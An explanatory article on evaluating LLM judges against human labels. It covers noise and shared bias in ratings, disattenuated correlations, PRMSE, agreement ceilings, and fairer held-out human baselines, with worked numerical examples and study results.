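# Can an LLM judge measure quality better than the human labels it disagrees with?

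## What is being measured, and what the claim of a better judge means

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares pieces of work in place of a human rater. Researchers use such judges to grade summaries, essays, chatbot answers and software, and social scientists use them to sort texts into categories. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that under 1% of those from before 2023 used LLM judges. Among those from 2025, 46% used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation. To test a judge, researchers normally compare its verdicts with labels that people gave to the same items, and they count each mismatch against the judge. But people mislabel things too, so the label might be the one that is wrong, and a judge might in principle measure quality better than the labels researchers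 use to test it.

Suppose two students write essays on whether a town should close its main street to cars. Essay A is tidy, with five paragraphs, clean grammar and a few reasons in favour. Essay B has spelling mistakes and a clumsy opening, but it answers the best objection, that shopkeepers will lose trade. Three teachers compare the essays. Two pick A, so the dataset records A as the better essay, but the LLM judge picks B.

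The judge may have made a mistake, since B might be longer and language models have a known tendency to favour long answers. The label may be wrong, because it rests on a single vote and one of the teachers may have been tired. Or the teachers and the judge may have answered different questions, with the judge asked for the stronger argument and the teachers marking the essays as they would in class, spelling included. In that case both verdicts can be right. An agreement score cannot separate these explanations, because the disagreement counts as an error by the judge in all three cases.

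Trimming B to the length of A would show whether length drove the judge's choice. Giving the teachers the judge's instructions would show whether they disagreed with the judge because they were asked a different question. Asking thirty more teachers would show whether the two-to-one vote was a fluke, but it would not reveal a bias that teachers share. If nearly all of them are too impressed by tidy grammar, A would win again by a wider margin.

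Judges and humans answer different questions in practice. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a model and a person checked the same 521 fields of bibliographic entries and agreed on 80.4% of them. They repeatedly disagreed about pairs of identifiers in which one belonged to a preprint and the other to the published article. The model marked these pairs more harshly than the person, who counted them as partial matches because both identifiers lead to versions of the same work. It is hard to call either mark wrong without first deciding what the field is for.

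*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a more damaging case. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that AI agents asserted, but their judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's error. Three capable judges made the same mistake under the same scoring, so a better model would not have fixed it.

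### How a judge works and how researchers check it

An LLM judge is mostly a prompt. The researcher describes the task, usually with a rubric (a description of what to look for and what each score means), adds the item to be judged, and asks for an answer in a fixed form. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical example, in which researchers had Llama-2 assess software requirements. Their prompt contains the name and explanation of one quality characteristic, the project description, the requirement, and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" and then explain. Other judges give a score, for example from 0 to 4. In a pairwise design, the judge compares two items and picks the better one or declares a tie.

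Researchers usually check a judge by having several people rate each item, reducing those ratings to one label per item, and calculating how often the judge agrees with the label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe and then criticise this method in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, five experts labelled a sample of the work that three judges were to score. Agreement between judge and experts was between 0.77 and 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). This was within the range of agreement among the experts, and the paper cites it as support for letting the judges score everything else. Yang and colleagues found that only 254 of 679 text-generation papers that used a judge compared it with human judgments.

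### Constructs, labels and two kinds of error

A *construct* is the thing a researcher wants to measure, such as writing quality or factual consistency. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which one can measure directly. For writing quality, researchers can only collect scores that ought to depend on it. The *latent quality* of an essay is how much of the construct it really has, whatever score anyone gives it. The *reference label* is the human-derived label that researchers compare the judge's output with, often a mean, median or majority of several ratings. The *panel* is the particular group of people who supplied those ratings. In the street example, the reference label is "A is better", the panel is three teachers, and the latent quality of either essay is unknown.

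Errors in scores can be random or consistently in one direction. *Reliability* is the extent to which scores are free of random error, so that an item gets the same score from another rater, or from the same rater a week later. *Validity* is the extent to which scores reflect the construct, and consistent errors reduce it. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is perfectly reliable, but the consistent error makes its readings less valid.

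A judge's consistency is easy to confuse with its validity because standard reliability statistics are described in terms of true quality. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a reliability of 0.7 to mean that 70% of the variation in a judge's estimated scores reflects true quality differences and 30% is measurement error. But the calculation uses only the judge's own ratings under varied prompts. If the judge consistently rewards length, that preference is counted in the 70%. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind when they edited texts and compared the verdicts of seven judges. Steady judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit left the construct being judged unchanged, but 0.319 for changing it when a small edit altered the construct.

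### Imitation, lower noise and better tracking

People who say that an LLM judge is "as good as a human", or better, may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that the judge imitates people, and agreement statistics are the right evidence for it. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models and three expert annotators grade the same 1,994 answers against a supplied correct answer. They then tested whether each model's pattern of agreement would stand out among the humans', and for 23 models it did not. The result is useful to anyone who wants a stand-in for those annotators. But agreement with the labels can't show that a judge is better than they are, because a perfect imitator would reproduce every mistake in them.

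A bolder claim is that the judge is less noisy than one human. Four of the models that Han and colleagues tested agreed with the individual annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with one another (the best reached a kappa of 0.813, against 0.801 among humans). Han and colleagues call these models "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable or oversimplify hard cases. This pattern can arise because when one annotator makes a mistake, the other two usually do not, and a judge that stays near the middle of the panel agrees with those two.

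Such a judge gives a good estimate of the *true score*, which is the average rating an item would get from an unlimited number of raters of the same kind. The name is unfortunate because the true score still contains any bias those raters share. If teachers in general overrate tidy grammar, the true score of tidy writing will be too high, and even a judge with no random noise would fully reproduce that error.

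To claim that a judge is better than the reference labels is to claim that its verdicts follow latent quality more closely than the labels do. No agreement statistic can establish this, because it treats the labels as correct by definition and marks the judge down even when the judge is right and the label is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that error rates calculated from human labels describe how well a judge matches the annotator. Recovering the judge's real error rates requires outside knowledge of how often the annotator errs, plus an assumption about how the two sets of errors relate. Showing that a judge beats its labels therefore requires either a *criterion*, which is an outside fact such as a correct answer or a later outcome, or a further review that is more trustworthy than the first labels.

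### Where a judge could beat the label

For factual consistency, the stronger claim clearly makes sense, because the construct is a relation between two texts, whether the source supports the statement. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dialogue dataset. The source text calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated sentence is "She is the nominee in 2016." The human label is "inconsistent", while a group of language models put the probability of "consistent" at 0.98. Anyone can read the two texts and see that the label is wrong. After expert review, Nahum and colleagues put label errors at 6% to 21% in their samples from four datasets, so a judge could do better than the labels. The construct still needs a careful definition, as we saw with the judge that flagged reports of teammates' errors.

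Writing quality can't be checked against a second text, and readers differ a great deal in how they judge it. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 distinguished readers graded 300 student papers, and the median correlation between readers was .31. Some of that disagreement is noise, which averaging removes, but some may not be. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) samples each judgment seven times in its creative-writing evaluation. It warns that repetition evens out random variation in the judge but doesn't resolve cases where the "true" order of two creative texts is not well defined. If two texts have no true order, neither the judge nor the human label can be more correct.

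When an LLM judge and human annotators disagree about writing, the difference is not necessarily a matter of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents 1,800 pairs of creative texts, with correctness controlled and length roughly matched, where at least two of three trained annotators agreed on the better text. General-purpose models from 2025, with no special training for the task, matched the annotators' choice 53.9% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If the judges and the annotators had both tracked the same quality even moderately well, they would have agreed more often. The labels were not noise either, because one model trained to write out its reasons before scoring texts matched 81.8% of the English labels. So the annotators were responding to something consistent that the general-purpose judges missed, but a model's agreement with those same annotators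 cannot show whether it was quality.

In some settings, quality is defined as what people prefer. If "the better reply" means the reply that most users would choose, a judge cannot measure quality better than the users' own choices do. It can still predict the whole population's choice more accurately than three sampled users do, but this is again the claim about noise in the labels.

A recorded choice is not always a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which examines the human choices that developers use to train chatbots, distinguishes genuine preferences from answers given without any view because the task requires one, preferences formed on the spot, and artifacts of the questionnaire. A label of the other three kinds can be wrong about what the labeler wants. Showing this would require evidence that the labeler has a steadier preference, such as consistent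 answers when the question is repeated, and a judge's disagreement does not provide that evidence.

### What a human label is worth

Most of the field treats human judgment as the gold standard. Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 software engineering researchers, include validation against human judgment among their eight guidelines. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses people's scores as the standard. It concludes that language models are unreliable judges of creativity because, on human-written stories, a judge's scores had a rank correlation above 0.30 with people's scores on only one of 11 subjective dimensions (elaboration, which is close to length and detail). Stories are for human readers, so it would be strange to measure a kind of creativity that no reader recognised. But this is a reason to rely on human judgment in general,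 and a dataset contains only the judgments of a few people on a particular day.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply this point to both the judge and the human scores. Researchers who show that a judge correlates with human scores are relying on *convergent validity*, the idea that a new measure is sound if it correlates with an established measure of the same construct. The inference works only if someone has validated the established measure. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that nobody has really done this for human evaluation of generated text: studies define their criteria differently or not at all, instructions are vague, and annotators often understand a criterion in a way the researchers did not intend.

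Their main example is fluency in SummEval, a widely used set of human-rated summaries. The original annotators saw five summaries at once and rated how well written and grammatical individual sentences were on a scale of 1 to 5. Three later papers tested judges on those ratings. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale of 1 to 3, another gave no definition, and the third kept the original wording but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

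Yang and colleagues found median correlations between judges and humans near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, and took this as a sign that judges struggle with fine-grained criteria. They may be right, but if the judge and the annotators often work from different definitions of fluency, the instructions account for some of the poor agreement. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges replace the prompt's definition of a criterion with their own, and that relevance affects the judges' fluency scores. They do not argue that judges are better than the labels, and their argument undermines much of the evidence for judges without offering any other. In a follow-up, *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers document, among other things, what they mean to evaluate, how they chose their criteria and what those criteria miss.

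Other researchers object to using a single label at all. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and describes a shift from treating disagreement as noise around one hidden truth to modelling it as a difference in perspective. For instance, community insiders label gang-related posts differently from academic annotators. A majority vote between them reflects the view of whichever group has more annotators, and a judge that disagrees with the vote may be agreeing with the other group. Anyone who claims that a judge is better than the label therefore needs to specify for whom it is better.

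Not all disagreement carries this kind of information. Xu and Jurgens also report that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks, and that demographic differences explain little of the disagreement on less socially charged tasks such as word similarity. Guerdan and colleagues make a related argument, without reference to groups, that an item may have more than one correct rating and that a form hides this if it forces people to pick one.

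### How social scientists document their human labels

If labels are to serve as the standard, readers need to know how good they are. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined how often readers can find this out. They collected 2,143 papers published in leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025, and kept those in which researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept. That left 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks, nearly all of which involved labelling text. The set is small, but it includes every such paper from those journals in that period.

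In 39 of the 50 tasks, the researchers compared the model's output with an accepted measurement, and in 30 tasks that measurement came from people. For eight tasks, the papers reported no validation. Where human labels were the standard, the annotators ranged from domain experts to students and crowdworkers, and the papers often did not report their expertise. For six tasks, the papers gave no figure for agreement between annotators, and some of the figures reported for other tasks were low or moderate. Some of the human-labelled samples were tiny, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. Missing documentation does not prove that the labels were bad, but it gives readers little basis for deciding whether to doubt the model or the labels when they disagree.

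The definitions were even less detailed. In 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, as when they asked a model whether a post was offensive without saying what counts as offensive. Desai and colleagues found underspecified concepts in the instructions for human annotators too. Annotators can at least agree on a shared meaning in meetings or bring one from their training, whereas a model's interpretation of "offensive" comes from patterns in its training data that nobody can inspect. When the annotators and the model disagree about a post, nobody can check a written definition to see which of them is wrong, or whether either is.

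## What measurement theory says about agreement with noisy or biased labels

Researchers can estimate how much random error in human labels lowers a judge's agreement with them, without deciding which individual labels are wrong. As early as 1888, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed treating the average verdict of competent critics as the true one, and each critic's difference from it as error. His main example was the marking of student essays. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for such errors, as Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. Psychologists and testing companies built *classical test theory* on this work, and researchers now apply the theory to LLM judges.

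### Ratings as true score plus noise

Classical test theory splits each rating into two parts:

$$X = T + e$$

Here X is the score that one teacher gives an essay, T is the essay's true score, and e is random error. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the true score and to other raters' errors. If a tired teacher marks an essay too low, for example, a colleague is no more likely to mark it too low as well.

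Under these assumptions, the true score is all that two teachers' marks have in common. If both teachers are equally noisy, the correlation between their marks is therefore the share of the variance in marks that comes from the true score:

$$\mathrm{Cor}(H_1,H_2)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

This share is the reliability of a single rating. One teacher's marks correlate with the true score at the square root of the reliability, which is larger than the reliability itself. This correlation is higher than the one between two teachers' marks because the true score contains no noise.

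A comparison between a judge (M) and one teacher also suffers from the teacher's noise once. Dividing by the same square root removes the effect:

$$\mathrm{Cor}(M,T)=\frac{\mathrm{Cor}(M,H)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Cor}(H_1,H_2)}}$$

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula for machine scoring of tests. The result is called the *disattenuated* correlation because "attenuation" is the statistical term for how noise weakens a correlation.

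Suppose two teachers' marks correlate at 0.49 and the judge's marks correlate with one teacher's at 0.56. The square root of 0.49 is 0.70, so one teacher correlates with the true score at 0.70 and the judge at 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. The judge is therefore closer than a single teacher to the verdict that an unlimited number of teachers would give, even though its correlation with one teacher is only 0.56. The two formulas imply that a judge beats one human exactly when its correlation with a human is higher than the correlation between two humans.

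A reliability of 0.49 is realistic. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a reliability between 0.492 and 0.545 for a single human rating of interpretations that language models wrote for qualitative research.

A judge's correlation with human raters is hard to interpret without knowing how well the raters correlate with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which judges correlated with experts at between 0.40 and 0.94, with a median of 0.69. If 0.69 is a correlation with one expert, and experts correlate with each other at 0.49, the judge's correlation with the true score is 0.99. If experts correlate with each other at 0.90, it is only 0.73, far below a single expert's 0.95. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so correcting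 for annotator noise would raise a judge's correlation by less than 2%. Noise can't explain much of a judge's disagreement with labels that consistent.

The correction is valid only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the noise in the ratings used for the test. This condition fails if a developer has tuned the judge's prompt on those same ratings, because the judge may then reproduce some of their noise.

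The rule about beating one human also requires interchangeable raters. Suppose a careful teacher correlates with the true score at 0.9 and a careless one at 0.5, and they therefore correlate with each other at 0.45. A judge that correlates with the true score at 0.7 will correlate with the two teachers at 0.63 and 0.35, or 0.49 on average. The judge passes the test because 0.49 is higher than 0.45, although it is more accurate than only the careless teacher.

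Psychologists often use a version of the formula that also divides by the square root of the other measure's reliability, as in *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment*. For a judge, this would estimate how well it would do if its scores had no random variation. To find out how good the judge's actual scores are, one should correct only for noise in the human ratings.

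Small samples also make these correlations imprecise. With 100 essays, correlations of 0.56 and 0.49 each have a standard error of about 0.07, as large as the gap between them. An estimated disattenuated correlation can even exceed 1, the maximum for a true correlation. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting such values as 1.0 and warns that the correction is no substitute for precise measurement.

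### When the raters share a bias

The formula estimates how well a judge tracks the true score, which includes any bias the raters share. For example, teachers asked to mark the strength of an argument might all give some extra credit for tidy grammar. If 50% of the variance in their marks comes from the argument, 20% from the shared taste for tidiness and 30% from noise, and the three are unrelated, then two teachers' marks correlate at 0.70, because the teachers agree about tidiness as well as about arguments.

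A perfect measure of argument strength has a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with one teacher's marks. A judge that measures argument strength perfectly but also copies the teachers' bias has a correlation of √0.7, or 0.84, with those marks. Choosing the judge with the higher agreement would therefore mean choosing the worse measure of argument strength. The table also includes a judge that gives tidiness twice as much weight as the teachers do and, for comparison, another teacher.

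| Who is scoring | Correlation with one teacher | With the average of ten | With the average of unlimited teachers | With argument strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure of the argument | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Judge that copies the bias | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Judge that doubles the bias | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Another teacher | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

More teachers don't help, because averaging removes only the noise. The perfect measure stays behind both biased judges however large the panel is.

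The rule for beating one human can now err in both directions. The judge that doubles the bias passes easily, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.70, although it measures arguments worse than the teacher does. The perfect measure only just passes. If shared bias and noise each made up 0.25 of the variance, two teachers would correlate at 0.75 and the perfect measure would fail.

We can conclude from the rule that a judge is closer to the construct than one human only if we assume that the raters share no bias, and their ratings can't confirm that assumption. Argument strength and the taste for tidiness both appear in the data as agreement between teachers, so we can't separate the 0.5 from the 0.2 using the marks alone. Statistical models that combine several raters without any trusted labels have the same problem.

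Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to correct correlations for attenuation, the weakening caused by measurement error. Schmidt and Hunter proposed in 1999 that researchers should routinely make this correction when they test theories. *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002) replied that corrected correlations are not correlations between constructs. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* discusses the dispute in relation to a university admissions test and reports the critics' objection that calling a statistical average a "true score" doesn't make it a meaningful psychological concept. For LLM judges, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes two panels that are each reliable but measure different things, a difference that correcting for noise does not reveal.

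A judge's own bias can also lead to wrong conclusions when its agreement with people is high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined tests that use judge scores to determine whether one AI system is better than another. Even with judges that scored high on standard agreement statistics, these tests could produce far too many false positives, reporting a difference where there was none. For most agreement statistics on rating-scale data, the risk was worst when agreement was high. One plausible reason is that when a judge has little random noise, even a slight preference for one system's style looks statistically significant. The paper recommends always correcting such comparisons with a sample of human labels, a correction that assumes those labels are unbiased.

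### How high agreement can go

If labels are noisy, even a perfect scorer will not agree with them completely. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) calculates the highest possible agreement for essays marked by two people. It measures agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which corrects for chance and weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Kappa behaves much like a correlation, except that it also falls when the machine gives higher scores than the humans do or spreads its scores more widely or narrowly.

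The reference label in Uto's setting is the average of two raters' marks. Averaging halves the noise variance, so the label is more reliable than either mark alone. Uto's *theoretical ceiling* is the agreement that a perfect predictor of the true score would reach with this average, and it equals the square root of the average's reliability. Uto's *human-like ceiling* is the agreement that a machine exactly as noisy as one human would reach, and it equals the square root of the product of a single mark's reliability and the average's reliability.

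Given the earlier reliability of 0.49 for a single mark, the average of two marks has a reliability of 0.66. The theoretical ceiling is then 0.81 and the human-like ceiling 0.57, while the two humans agree with each other at only 0.49. Researchers often use human agreement as the target for a machine, but Uto shows that this target is too low. A machine exactly as accurate as one teacher would score 0.57 against the average and appear to beat human agreement, because the average contains less noise than the single mark each teacher was compared with.

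Uto checked the theoretical ceiling on simulated essays with known true scores. Under the heaviest noise, a perfect scorer reached 0.797, close to the 0.806 that the formula predicted, while the simulated humans agreed with each other at 0.482. On ELLIPSE, a real collection of essays by English learners, human agreement averaged 0.501, the human-like ceiling (what Uto would expect of a machine with one human's noise) 0.577, and the theoretical ceiling 0.816. One trained scoring model had reached 0.685 on ELLIPSE, well above the human-like ceiling and well below the theoretical one, though with a different split of the data. On ASAP, a second collection with more consistent raters, the three averages were closer together, at 0.754, 0.805 and 0.926.

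These ceilings assume that raters' errors are independent and equally large, that the label is a mean or a sum, and that the machine's scores have the same average and spread as the humans'. Uto notes that if raters share a bias, the ceiling for an ideal model may be lower than the formula gives. In the grammar example with two teachers, the formula puts the ceiling at 0.91, but a perfect measure of argument strength would reach only 0.77. A developer would mistake the gap for room to improve, when the measure could close it only by copying the teachers' preference for tidy grammar.

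The objection has much less force when the raters' shared view is the thing to measure. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) compares models with the average of several people's ratings. It uses one ceiling for a typical human, based on how well each rater agrees with the others, and another for an ideal model with no rater noise. If the question is how people read a description, a tendency they share is part of the answer.

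When raters barely agree, the ceiling on a judge's expected correlation with their ratings can be very low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation, and the reliability of those averages was about 0.093. Even an error-free score could then be expected to correlate with them at only about 0.30. The paper treats this figure as context that depends on the assumptions, because differences between tasks as well as between raters lower the reliability. The reliability estimate is also imprecise, and its reported interval implies a ceiling anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40. The averages are therefore too noisy to show whether a judge that correlates with them at 0.25 is excellent or poor.

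### Scoring a judge against the true score

Testing companies use a statistic called the *proportional reduction in mean-squared error* (PRMSE), which corrects for noise in the human labels and also penalises a machine for being too lenient or too strict. It gives the share of the variance in true scores that a machine's scores explain. The idea comes from *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005), which used mean-squared error to decide whether a test should report separate scores for its parts. These scores are often noisy because they rest on few questions. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs large-scale exams, later applied the idea to machine scoring.

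The definition compares the machine's average squared error with the error one would make by giving every essay the mean score:

$$\mathrm{PRMSE}=1-\frac{\mathrm{E}[(M-T)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

PRMSE is 1 for a machine that predicts true scores perfectly, 0 for one that does no better than predicting the mean, and negative for one that does worse. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses PRMSE to test language models as graders of Massachusetts school exams, and cites a value of −0.62 for models that graded short answers without any examples.

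Nobody observes T, but if human errors are random, one can subtract their average effect from the judge's squared distance to human marks. Suppose, as before, that human marks have a variance of 1 and that two humans' marks correlate at 0.49, so 0.49 of the variance belongs to the true score and 0.51 is noise. If the judge's average squared distance from a single human mark is 0.686, subtracting the 0.51 of noise leaves 0.176 as the judge's own squared error. That is 36% of the true-score variance, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, the square of the 0.80 that the correction for attenuation gave. PRMSE equals that square whenever the judge's scores have the average and spread that minimize its squared error, and is lower otherwise.

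*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) tests the correction on simulated data with 10,000 responses whose true scores are known, 200 human raters with different amounts of noise, and 25 scoring systems. The same scores from one system correlated at 0.69 with the average of two noisy raters and at 0.86 with the average of two consistent raters. The share of variance in the human marks that the system explained ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. But each simulated rater's errors were independent and averaged zero, so the true score and the right answer were the same. The simulation therefore shows that PRMSE corrects for noise, but not how it behaves when raters share a bias.

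PRMSE also requires a good estimate of the noise, and therefore a random sample of responses that two people have marked. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000. With only 100 such responses and noisy raters, some of their PRMSE estimates were around 1.6, which is impossible for a share of variance. They did not determine what happens when raters make larger errors on hard items than on easy ones. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares, 2024) makes a more general assumption, that the statistical model behind the calculation is correct. This assumption applies both to reliability, which describes how well true scores explain observed scores, and to PRMSE, which describes how well observed scores predict latent ones.

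There is no agreed value at which PRMSE is high enough, and similar values can have different consequences because the kind of error a judge makes can matter more than the total amount. Casabianca and colleagues altered the machine's scores on one question of an English test for schoolchildren and recalculated everyone's result. Raising the scores until PRMSE fell to 0.661 left 92% of pupils at the same proficiency level on a shortened test, while spreading out the scores until PRMSE fell to 0.678 left almost 99% at the same level.

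### Three statistics that describe the answers instead of the judge

All the methods above need at least two human ratings for some of the items. Classical test theory also has statistics that need only one set of scores, which makes them attractive to anyone who has a judge but no human labels. Zhu (2026) tested three of these statistics in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*.

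Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Zhu chose which claims each answer contained, so the correct verdict on every item was known without human annotators. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180. It was wrong on 4.72% of the checklist items, nearly always because it credited an answer with a claim that was missing. Zhu then calculated each statistic from the judge's verdicts and again from the correct ones. The figures below that depend on a pass mark use five claims out of ten.

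| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual accuracy of pass/fail decisions | 0.928 | 1.000 |

*KR-20* (the Kuder–Richardson coefficient) measures whether answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. It depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers more varied. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% got values of 0.45 and 0.46, respectively, on differently constructed sets. The near-tie in the table is partly luck, because the judge's mistakes clustered in particular answers and questions. Scattered mistakes at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47.

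The *dependability index* is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. It can be mistaken for the probability of a correct pass/fail decision because it lies between 0 and 1 and takes the pass mark into account, but flawless verdicts scored only 0.543 on it, lower than the judge's score.

*Livingston–Lewis accuracy* treats the ten checklist items as a sample from a larger set that the examiner might have used, and estimates the probability that the result on these ten matches the result on the whole set. An exam board may well want to know that, but someone checking a judge wants to know whether it marked these ten items correctly. For that purpose the statistic is misleading, because it again scored error-free verdicts lower than the judge's.

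Each statistic is valid under its own assumptions, but it is a mistake to read the result as a property of the judge. One judge marked everything with one prompt, so there is no variation between judges or prompts from which to estimate the judge's contribution. Zhu concludes that claims about the judge require either correct labels or deliberate variation in the scoring, such as rewording the prompt. The evidence comes from one model and artificial answers, and excluding unusable outputs left only 13 questions, but the argument about missing variation does not depend on those details.

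The item response theory paper from the previous section, which does vary the prompt, treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu criticises this too. Reliability depends on how much the judged texts differ, so the same judge can fall below 0.7 on a set of similar essays and rise above it on a mixed set. The correlation between human raters also depends on how much the texts differ. If the essays in the earlier example had twice the variance in true scores, the same teachers' scores, with the same noise, would correlate at 0.66 instead of 0.49. A judge's correlation with people on one dataset therefore shouldn't be compared with a human-human correlation from another.

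## Comparing a judge with a held-out human rater

Papers on LLM judges often compare the judge's rate of agreement with the majority of human raters to the rate at which two human raters agree with each other. This comparison favours the judge, because a majority vote, like the averaged marks in Uto's study, contains less noise than a single rating. The judge can therefore have the higher figure without being better than a human rater.

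Suppose three raters each choose the better of two essays. Each rater is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which adds up to 58% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three are right, which happens 78.4% of the time. A judge that is also right 70% of the time therefore agrees with the majority at a rate of

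$$0.7 \times 0.784 + 0.3 \times 0.216 = 0.614$$

The judge scores 61% and the humans 58%, although all of them are right 70% of the time. A judge that is right only 65% of the time would still score 58.5%. Larger panels increase the judge's advantage. With nine raters, the majority is right 90% of the time, and a judge as accurate as each rater agrees with it 66% of the time. With a huge panel, the majority is almost always right, so a judge that is right 59% of the time would still appear better than raters who are right 70% of the time.

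A fair comparison scores the judge and the human against the same target. One option is to compare the judge with individual raters. In this example, the judge agrees with each rater 58% of the time, the same rate at which the raters agree with one another. The other option is to use a *held-out human*, a rater whom the researcher removes from the panel and scores against the remaining raters. Removing the rater matters because counting their own vote in the majority inflates their agreement with it. In the panel of three, each rater would agree with a majority that included their own vote 79% of the time.

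### A study of persuasive arguments

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. To check the judge, they asked 288 people to each compare ten pairs from a set of 50. The judge agreed with the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. The paper calls the judge's figure "substantially above the human pairwise baseline".

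A fairer baseline is the share of participants who sided with the majority on the average pair, which was 65.2% in the same results. This is how often a typical participant agreed with the majority. (About 58 people rated each pair, so including the participant's own vote makes little difference.) Against this baseline, the judge's lead is 7 percentage points instead of 16. The judge matched the majority on 36 of the 50 pairs (72.0%), and a typical participant would have matched it on about 33, a difference that could easily be luck.

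Bamberger and colleagues also ran a held-out check. They removed each participant in turn and measured how often the judge agreed with the remaining participants at least as well as the removed person did. The judge did so 84.1% of the time. This figure overstates its lead because ties count in the judge's favour, and there is a tie whenever the judge and the removed person choose the same argument. Two participants chose the same argument 56% of the time, and when they differed, each was equally likely to be on the majority's side. Another participant in the judge's place would therefore have scored about 56 + 22 = 78%. By a similar calculation, a coin toss would have scored about 67%.

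### Sorting items by human disagreement

Judges often look best on the items people disagree about. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined this in several datasets, including MNLI, in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet. The table gives agreement as *Krippendorff's alpha*, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

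| MNLI items | Share of items | Humans with one another | Judge with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Elangovan and colleagues argue that the judge only appears to match the humans over all items because some of the items are noisy. If it approximated the human majority, they say, it would agree with that majority almost perfectly on the clear items, but it does not.

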